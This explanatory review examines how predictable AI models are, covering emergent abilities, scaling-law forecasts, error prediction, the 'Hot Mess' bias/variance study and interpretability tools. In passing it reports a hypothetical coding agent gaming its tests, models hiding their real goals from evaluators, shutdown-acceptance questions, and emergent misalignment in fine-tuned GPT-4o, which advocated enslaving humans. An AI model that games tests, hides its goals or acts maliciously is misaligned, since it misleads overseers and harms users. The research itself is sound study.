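Zhao and colleagues showed that abilities can depend on luck, but they did not show what successful models learn that failed ones don't. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from that token. Together, these weights form the head's attention pattern.

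One study used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each using a different random seed. In one task, the model received a sequence ending in 9, followed by the same sequence without its last token. The researchers counted the ability as present when 9 was the model's most likely next token.

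Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the right token, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The attention patterns changed at the same point. Two of the important heads had spread their weights almost evenly until then, but now one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

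Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the patterns caused the leap by taking them from the copy just after the leap and imposing them on the copy just before. Changing up to 16 heads this way recovered most of the ability. They found similar leaps in three other tasks, including identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

They then built an artificial task in which they knew the correct attention pattern. A small network received 16 binary digits and had to compute 16 new ones. Each new digit depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right inputs for another output digit. Networks trained from different random seeds learned the output digits in different orders. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task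 smoothly and almost at once. With 32 digits and no attention bias, it could not learn patterns in which each output depended on a moderate number of inputs.

This gives abrupt abilities a physical cause inside the model, which a curve of test scores can't do, but it doesn't yet allow forecasts. Baherwani and colleagues found the important heads in Pythia by examining each model after it had gained the ability, so they could explain the leap but not predict when it would happen. Ten seeds is also a small sample. If the true chance of success were 74%, all ten models would still succeed about 5% of the time.

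### Whether size brings unpredictability

Larger models are not always less predictable. In most of these experiments, uncertainty about a particular ability rose with size and then fell again. Very small models reliably fail, sufficiently large ones reliably succeed, and most of the surprises come at sizes in between. If a training run has a 5% or 95% chance of producing the ability, a forecaster who bets on the likelier outcome will be wrong 5% of the time. If the chance is 50%, any bet will be wrong half the time.

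To show that larger models are less predictable overall, researchers would need evidence that more abilities fall within the uncertain range at larger sizes, and neither Zhao's group nor Baherwani's measured that. There is always a harder ability, so a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may be large enough to add reliably and still be in the uncertain range for some new skill. But this only means that the range moves as models grow. The grammar experiment is the best evidence that larger models are less predictable, because its larger networks could learn two different rules that the smaller ones could not apply consistently.

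Results from small models also leave a lot unsettled about frontier ones. A model with a trillion parameters is more than 2,000 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the study. The tasks were short and had one right answer, unlike planning a long project or breaking into a computer system. None of the models went through the heavy reinforcement learning that now produces much of the gain in capability. The Qwen models shared nearly all their starting parameters, so fully separate training runs might differ more. No developer can afford to train a frontier model 200 times to find out how much of the released model's performance was due to chance.

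Luck in training is less worrying because its effects are settled once training ends. The developer then has a single model with fixed parameters and can test it for the ability, although its answers may still vary between attempts. If somebody thinks to test for an ability, they can therefore discover it before people use the model, even if nobody could have forecast it.

### Forecasting large models from small ones

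If developers cannot repeat the large run, they can still repeat small ones. Lourie and colleagues studied how small the models can be before scaling laws stop working. Other researchers had concluded that laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie's group fitted them to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million.

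The result depended mainly on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each update shifts the parameters (the learning rate). When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. They still could not estimate one reliably with 16 combinations, but they found a rough law with 64 and an accurate one with 256.

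Small models needed so many attempts because few settings suited them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations brought the loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have about a 73% chance of finding a good combination for the larger model, while the smaller one needs 16 for the same chance. Larger models are more regular than small ones in this respect too, and some of the apparent disorder in small experiments comes from researchers trying too few settings.

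The forecasts worked over roughly a tenfold increase in size. Much further out they became unreliable, because small errors in the fitted floor *E* come to dominate the forecast. Lourie and colleagues ran into this when they compared two places to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Putting them before each main block of the network worked better at the sizes they tested. If they let each design have its own floor, the fitted curves crossed, and the other design was predicted to work better for very large models. If they gave both designs the same floor, which was also a reasonable assumption, the curves did not cross and the forecast was reversed.

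Forecasting abilities is harder still. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. To avoid this problem, they rely on the tendency of models trained on the same data to have the same abilities when they reach the same pre-training loss, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. A researcher who only wants to choose the better of two designs can then compare their losses instead of their abilities.

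This regularity is hard to reconcile with the Qwen experiment, in which training loss formed one cluster and exam results formed two. It may hold on average across many tasks but fail for an ability that a model is only just large enough to learn. Lourie and colleagues also say that it no longer holds when the training data change, as they usually do between generations of commercial models. Reinforcement learning can also change a model's abilities while leaving its pre-training loss unchanged.

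### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People can also forecast abilities without a scaling law, by estimating how quickly test scores will rise. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

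| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
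| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

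Other forecasts for the same period held up better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

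Todd gives two reasons why he predicted slower progress than occurred. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of 2 points rather than a doubling. A score that starts at 2% reaches 64% after five doublings, but only 12% after five gains of 2 points. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts improved.

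These errors are weak evidence that AI is inherently unpredictable. If it were, forecasters should have missed in both directions, and learning from their mistakes should have helped them less. The misses are also not independent, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress could have caused most of them. But the forecasters had an easier job than a developer who worries about emergent abilities, because they already knew which test to consider and only had to predict when a model would pass it.

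Extrapolation works best when progress keeps a constant pace, and the leading companies disagree about whether it has. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment. By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

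The research organisation METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A forecaster looking one year ahead would therefore have to allow for anything from 16 months to three years of progress at the old rate.

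Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that the evidence they saw often had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, past trends will be a poorer guide to the next few years, because of a feedback loop in how companies develop AI rather than the complexity of any one model.

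Forecasts of what AI can do outside tests can also be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the length of task that AI can complete with figures from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI had recorded in its own work and 41 times what Google had. Some of this gap probably comes from comparing tidy test problems with messier research tasks. Even so, forecasters whose predictions for FrontierMath were much too low could still expect too much too soon from a model that has to carry out a research project by itself.

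## Predicting where a model will err and how consistently

A developer who knows a finished model's average score still does not know which tasks it will get wrong, or whether it would get the same ones wrong again. Researchers can now forecast success on individual questions better than claims that AI is unpredictable suggest. Consistency is harder to assess, partly because the best-known measure of it can worsen as the model improves.

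### Errors on easy tasks

People tend to assume that anyone who can do hard sums can also do easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for AI. They used 32 models from 2020 to 2023, from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA families and from BLOOM, an open project by the research group BigScience.

The models did additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and office tasks such as rearranging a conference timetable. The prompts were worded in 15 ways. The researchers also asked people how hard such questions looked. They scored difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people who would probably fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35.

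Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. Nearly all the models did worse on questions that people found harder, so a user's sense of difficulty helped predict errors. But almost no level of difficulty was low enough for users to stop checking answers. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

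The way models failed also changed. Early models often produced text that obviously wasn't an answer, while later models gave plausible wrong answers. Suppose an early model gets 20% of questions right, avoids 50% and gets 30% wrong, while a later one gets 60% right and 40% wrong. The later model is much more capable, but it also gives more wrong answers that somebody has to catch. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, and the checkers often accepted wrong ones. Both the model and the person checking it had low error rates only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

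The paper supports premise 3 (that nobody can predict a system nobody understands) less strongly than its title suggests. Task difficulty predicted errors fairly well on average, but users had no range of tasks where they could rule errors out. The study also left out models that reason at length or use tools such as calculators.

### Forecasting success from what a task demands

Several of the same researchers then tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. A rating of 0 means the question does not require the ability, and the top rating is "5 or above". They ran 15 models on the questions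 and defined a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Comparing these levels gives a reason for the predicted failure without examining the model's internals.

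To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a small statistical program for each model. It used the ratings, plus one for how easy the answer was to guess, to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. A forecaster who knew only the model's average score would get 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on entire benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that they had never seen.

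These are the scores for some of the models:

| Model | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama, 11 billion | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama, 90 billion | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Within the Llama family, larger models' errors were easier to forecast, which is the opposite of what would happen if growing complexity made models less predictable. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because few were easy enough for the weakest models, and a forecaster has little information to use when nearly every question is too hard.

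Reasoning models fit the argument somewhat better. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the scores for reasoning models fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers mainly blame their set of questions, which covered too few of the possible combinations of demands and included too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. If they are right, more varied tests would close much of the gap.

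Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the same method, reports that it predicts whether GPT-4o and the largest Llama model will answer correctly with about 88% accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so someone who always forecast success would have been right 71% of the time. The method is a real improvement on that, but it is still wrong about roughly 12% of answers, which matters to anyone relying on a particular one. The questions were also short test items, and few resembled the work of an agent.

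Some errors come from the task and would remain however well anyone understood the model. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the desired answer that the request itself removes. Suppose a manager might want any of four equally likely report formats, which is two bits of uncertainty. If the request rules out two of them, one bit remains and the ceiling is one half. A larger model cannot raise the ceiling, because the request lacks the information needed to choose between the remaining formats, but a follow-up question or an earlier report could supply it.

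Majumdar distinguishes this kind of gap, which more context can close, from matters of taste that have no settled answer. Even without knowing anything about the model, a forecaster can therefore expect more errors on vague requests than on fully specified ones.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In a long answer, an early mistake can also lead to later ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied how errors build up in 11 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long factual answers, and an automated checker searched the web for support for each claim.

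The table gives results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on one set of questions. The last column is a rough calculation from the two before it, which come from slightly different statistical fits.

| Parameters | False or unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Approximate rate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
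| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The largest model in Chakrabarti's study made far fewer errors than the smallest, both at the start and at the end of an answer. Chakrabarti still concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their error rate grows faster over the course of an answer. But the largest model's relative rise is so large mainly because its error rate started so low. In percentage points, the error rate rose by about 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest. Users of a large model therefore can't rely much on a good opening to judge the rest of the answer.

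Better evidence for snowballing comes from comparing claims that follow a false claim with claims that follow a supported one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Errors became rarer but more clustered between the two models, as the chance of a false claim fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim but only from roughly 80% to 50% after a false one.

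To test for a cause, Chakrabarti compared the weaker model's next-token predictions with a stronger model's as the weaker one wrote. Where the predictions differed sharply, the experiment made the weaker model less likely to pick tokens on which the disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. In six models, this cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result shows that unlucky word choices cause many later errors, but the method is not yet a practical remedy, since anyone with the stronger model could use that instead.

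These later errors are also harder to detect. A common method is to sample several continuations and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In the Qwen3 models tested, that signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one. After the first mistake, the model's uncertainty about the next token quickly returned to normal. None of the models used a reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that check their work before answering.

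### Running the same task again

Most language models choose each token partly at random, so the same trained model can answer a question differently on different attempts. This randomness is separate from the randomness in training that makes one run turn out differently from another.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in agents built on 15 models. Its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the probability that the agent completes a given task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. The paper also measured whether agents took similar steps on each attempt, whether they coped with rewordings such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", and whether their stated confidence matched their results.

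Over 24 months of model releases, the agents' accuracy improved much more than their overall reliability. Rabanser and colleagues say research is most needed on consistency and on agents' ability to predict their own failures.

Inconsistency can also mislead people who choose between models. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed completely in another. Anyone who had seen only a good run would have ranked them among the best.

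### Bias and variance

Of the two exam models described earlier, which both scored 70%, one erred at random and the other always missed the same questions. Statisticians separate these cases by dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has only bias, while one whose readings vary but average to the correct weight has only variance.

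Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to ask how AI systems fail. The research was part of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. The team wanted to know whether a failing model consistently pursues the wrong outcome or behaves like "a hot mess", with no stable aim. They defined error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

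If a task has only two outcomes, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, a model that succeeds with probability *p* has an average score of *p*. Its bias is therefore 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Bias² and variance add up to 1 − *p*, which is the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this total error, so on a single task it equals *p*, the success rate.

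| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Rabanser's consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

If a model's accuracy improves from 50% to 90%, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. By Rabanser's measure, the model becomes much more consistent. It also becomes easier to predict, because someone who always predicts success is now wrong 10% of the time instead of 50%. High error-incoherence therefore does not mean a model is unpredictable.

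Across many tasks with two outcomes, error-incoherence equals the chance that a model would succeed if it retried a randomly chosen failure. For the two exam models, that chance is 0.7 and 0, so a second attempt would fix most of the first model's mistakes and none of the second's.

### What the "Hot Mess" experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down. They also fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench). Unless otherwise noted, the researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they gave each model ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three attempts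 with each set.

For software, they recorded whether each attempt passed each automatic check, so the formula for two outcomes applies directly. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bias was the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average probabilities, and variance was the average divergence between that average and the probabilities from each attempt. Other error measures gave similar patterns.

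The most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model used more reasoning tokens on average. In software tasks, it rose with the number of actions. For Qwen3 models answering the science questions, the pattern was almost identical at every size, even though the larger models got more answers right.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To check, the researchers split each question's attempts at the median length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. By contrast, deliberately allowing more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

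The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model took to reason about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group as models grew, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

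Suppose a model has a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, and a larger version cuts the bias² to 0.02 but the variance only to 0.1. Total error falls from 0.4 to 0.12, while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The larger model might avoid most of its remaining errors on another attempt.

Some of the drop on easy questions could also come from wrong answer keys, because the calculation assumes that every key is right. When a key is wrong, a strong model will give the correct answer every time, and the researchers will count that as a consistent error.

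They also built a small artificial system to test whether models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it consistently. An ordinary algorithm moved a point step by step towards the lowest part of a four-dimensional bowl. Networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate its steps, then had to make 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. On average, the larger networks ended close to the lowest point, but their individual final positions were still scattered around it.

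This experiment supports the main claim less directly than it appears to. The networks always chose the likeliest next digit, so the same starting point would have led to the same path every time. The variance came from differences between starting points and did not measure how much a model's behavior would vary if it tried the same task twice.

A survey gave a third piece of evidence about size. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the sample of opinions is small, and a simple creature may look coherent only because it can do so few things.

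### Averaging several answers

If errors vary from one attempt to the next, combining attempts should cancel some of them out. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* independent answers should reduce the variance to 1/*E* of its original value and leave the bias unchanged, which is what they found.

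Suppose a single answer has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, so error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging three answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and the total error from 0.4 to 0.2. Averaging 30 cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.11. Averaging more than 30 barely helps, because almost all of the remaining error is bias.

Taking the majority answer from several attempts can make a weak model less accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent attempts is right 97% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so voting makes its mistakes more regular. Voting among different models can have the same problem when they share the same errors.

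Agents have less opportunity to use this method, because a company cannot send ten emails and average the results. The method does work for plans and drafts, where the company can ask for ten versions of an email and choose one, and for actions in a resettable copy of the real system. Majumdar's theory suggests a related remedy for long outputs, in which a reliable checker corrects errors at intervals before they spread.

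### Criticisms and replies

The paper appeared in early 2026 and drew strong criticism online. Many critics objected to the word "incoherence", which the original version used without qualification. In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent undermines its own plans, which the measure does not capture. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as almost completely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, and a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

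The authors accepted much of this. They said they had studied only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether it stays consistent within one attempt. They changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised the accompanying blog post. One of them apologised for writing the post too hastily.

Critics also disputed the authors' claims about model size. They argued that in most comparisons between language models, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. The authors replied that the answer depended on how one weighed the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear increase. Those two, the survey and the artificial system, are the least like a commercial model at work. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe "an inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, which fits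 the evidence better.

The finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length is stronger, but critics questioned that too. One called it trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes. But on a task with two outcomes, a lower success rate means lower error-incoherence, so making every task harder could just as easily have lowered the measure. The rise means that on longer tasks, a larger share of failures are ones the model might have avoided on another attempt.

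Another critic accepted that comparing attempts at the same question dealt with simple differences in difficulty, but suggested that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering. Uncertainty might also cause a model both to reason for longer and to answer less consistently, without the length causing the inconsistency. An unusually long attempt is therefore worth checking, but cutting it short may not help.

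The deepest disagreement was about much more capable systems. Critics pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build agents that can pursue a goal through long tasks, and that an agent unable to do this would not be very capable. They added that a system can be dangerous without being very coherent, just as people are inconsistent but still have great power over other animals. A model that hides its real goal might also look harmless while anyone is measuring it.

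The authors replied that companies train models to make fewer errors of any kind, without specifically targeting how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. They said that consistent scheming would show up as bias, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. But the trends here are much less regular than the scaling laws for loss. They differ between easy and hard questions and between model families, and the Qwen3 models used to study size had at most 32 billion parameters. The paper is reasonable evidence about how the models of 2025 failed on tasks with clear answers, but very weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would pursue a harmful goal.

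### If failures look like accidents

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The harm is as bad as if the AI had planned the meltdown, but preventing it would take different precautions than preventing a planned one.

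Testing would have to change first if models erred inconsistently. If a model makes the same mistake every time it meets a certain situation, one test of that situation will reveal it. If it makes the mistake on one attempt in 20, a single test has a 95% chance of missing it, and there is a 21% chance that all 30 tests in a run of 30 will miss it. Much rarer failures need methods other than repeated testing.

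A second attempt would also be a useful check, because when two attempts disagree, the operator knows that at least one is wrong and can stop before acting. Agreement is less reassuring, because a model with a stable wrong goal could give the same harmful answer every time, and an operator who relied on repetition would become more confident in it. Catching this error requires a check that is independent of the model's goal, such as a person's review or a separate test of the result.

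The paper also concludes that if capable models are unlikely to develop a stable goal of their own by accident, researchers should worry relatively more about the goals that developers give them by mistake. Bias can arise because a model misses the objective it was trained on or because that objective differs from what its developers wanted. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the agent learns to write programs that recognise the tests and print the expected answers. Better training on the same reward would make the agent exploit the tests more reliably.

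The experiments could provide little evidence about the danger of a badly chosen reward, because the authors chose tasks whose targets they considered clear. They expect bias from such a reward to dominate an agent's errors as its other errors shrink. The agent's failures would then become more consistent, and a developer who had noticed the flaw in the reward could predict many of them.

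## Explaining behaviour from inside the model

A developer can forecast many of a model's errors from what a task demands, without looking inside the model, but this works less well for untested behaviour. Interpretability researchers hope to help predict such behaviour by finding the internal causes of what a model does. Their results bear on premise 2 of the argument, that makers understand complex models less, and premise 3, that nobody can predict a system that nobody understands.

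### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. The simplest way to interpret them would be to find out which texts activate a single unit, or neuron. The main obstacle, as Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, is that a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts.

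The usual explanation for why a neuron has no single meaning is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent French, tax law and cooking. It can give each concept a direction, meaning a fixed combination of the two activations: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax law and (−0.5, −0.87) for cooking. All three concepts affect the first neuron, so it has no single meaning. But if only one concept is present at a time, the activations (−1, 1.74) can only mean tax law, at strength 2. If all three are present equally, the activations cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

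The arrangement works because most concepts don't appear in most texts. Real layers also have far more neurons, so they have room for a huge number of directions that hardly interfere with one another.

### Separating activations into features

To find these directions, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of features, *f*, nearly all of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

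*f* = *σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training sets the numbers in *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The function *σ* filters the features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction, so the autoencoder rebuilds *x* by adding a few directions, each scaled by its feature's value.

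In its simplest form, the training objective has two parts:

squared error in rebuilding *x* + *λ* × number of active features

An extra feature is worth using only if it cuts the squared error by more than *λ*. If *λ* is small, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations accurately but uses too many features at once for a person to follow. As *λ* increases, it uses fewer features but rebuilds the activations less accurately.

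Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. Instead, they read the texts where a feature is active and propose a label, such as "online scams". McDougall's group automated this step. A language model read texts that did and did not activate a feature, wrote an explanation, and then used it to predict which other texts would activate the feature. Explanations of rarely active features tended to pass this test more easily than explanations of common ones.

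### Testing whether a feature causes anything

Researchers can learn from a label which texts a feature accompanies, but the feature may have no effect on the model's answers. To find out whether it does, they have to change something inside the model.

One method is activation patching. In Kendiukhov's example, researchers run a model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and save the activations of one component. They then run the model on the same sentence with "Colosseum" swapped in and substitute the saved activations. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carried information that determined the answer. Researchers can also put the wrong activations into a correct run. If the answer becomes wrong, the correct answer depended on that component.

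Another method, called steering, adds a multiple of a feature's direction, *d*, to the activations while the model is writing:

new *x* = *x* + *αd*

A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If *α* is too large, the output turns into nonsense, so researchers usually limit it to values at which nearly all answers still make sense.

### How much of a model the tools cover

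Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, was the largest open set of these tools at the time. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. That is over 20 times the roughly 44 billion parameters in the five models combined, although many of the tools are alternative versions of the same tool.

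Having tools for every layer does not explain every calculation a model performs. A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network. A transcoder imitates the calculation that one part of a layer performs, which helps researchers trace how one feature leads to another. McDougall's group trained cross-layer transcoders to trace chains of causes through the whole network, but only for the two smallest Gemma models. The computation required rises steeply with depth because a feature in one layer can contribute to that layer and every later one. A 20-layer network has 210 such pairs of layers, and a 60-layer network has 1,830. For the larger Gemma models, the multi-layer tools cover only four layers.

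Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Narrow ones miss features that wider ones find, and a wide one may split a single broad feature into several specific ones. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure their quality, so they cannot yet reliably measure how much of a model they understand.

### From insecure code to a "toxic persona"

The best-known case of researchers tracing unexpected behaviour to a model's internal features began in early 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set paired 6,000 requests for code with answers that had security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

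*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two comparisons that helped narrow down the cause of the misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough by themselves, and the context in which the model learned to write them also mattered.

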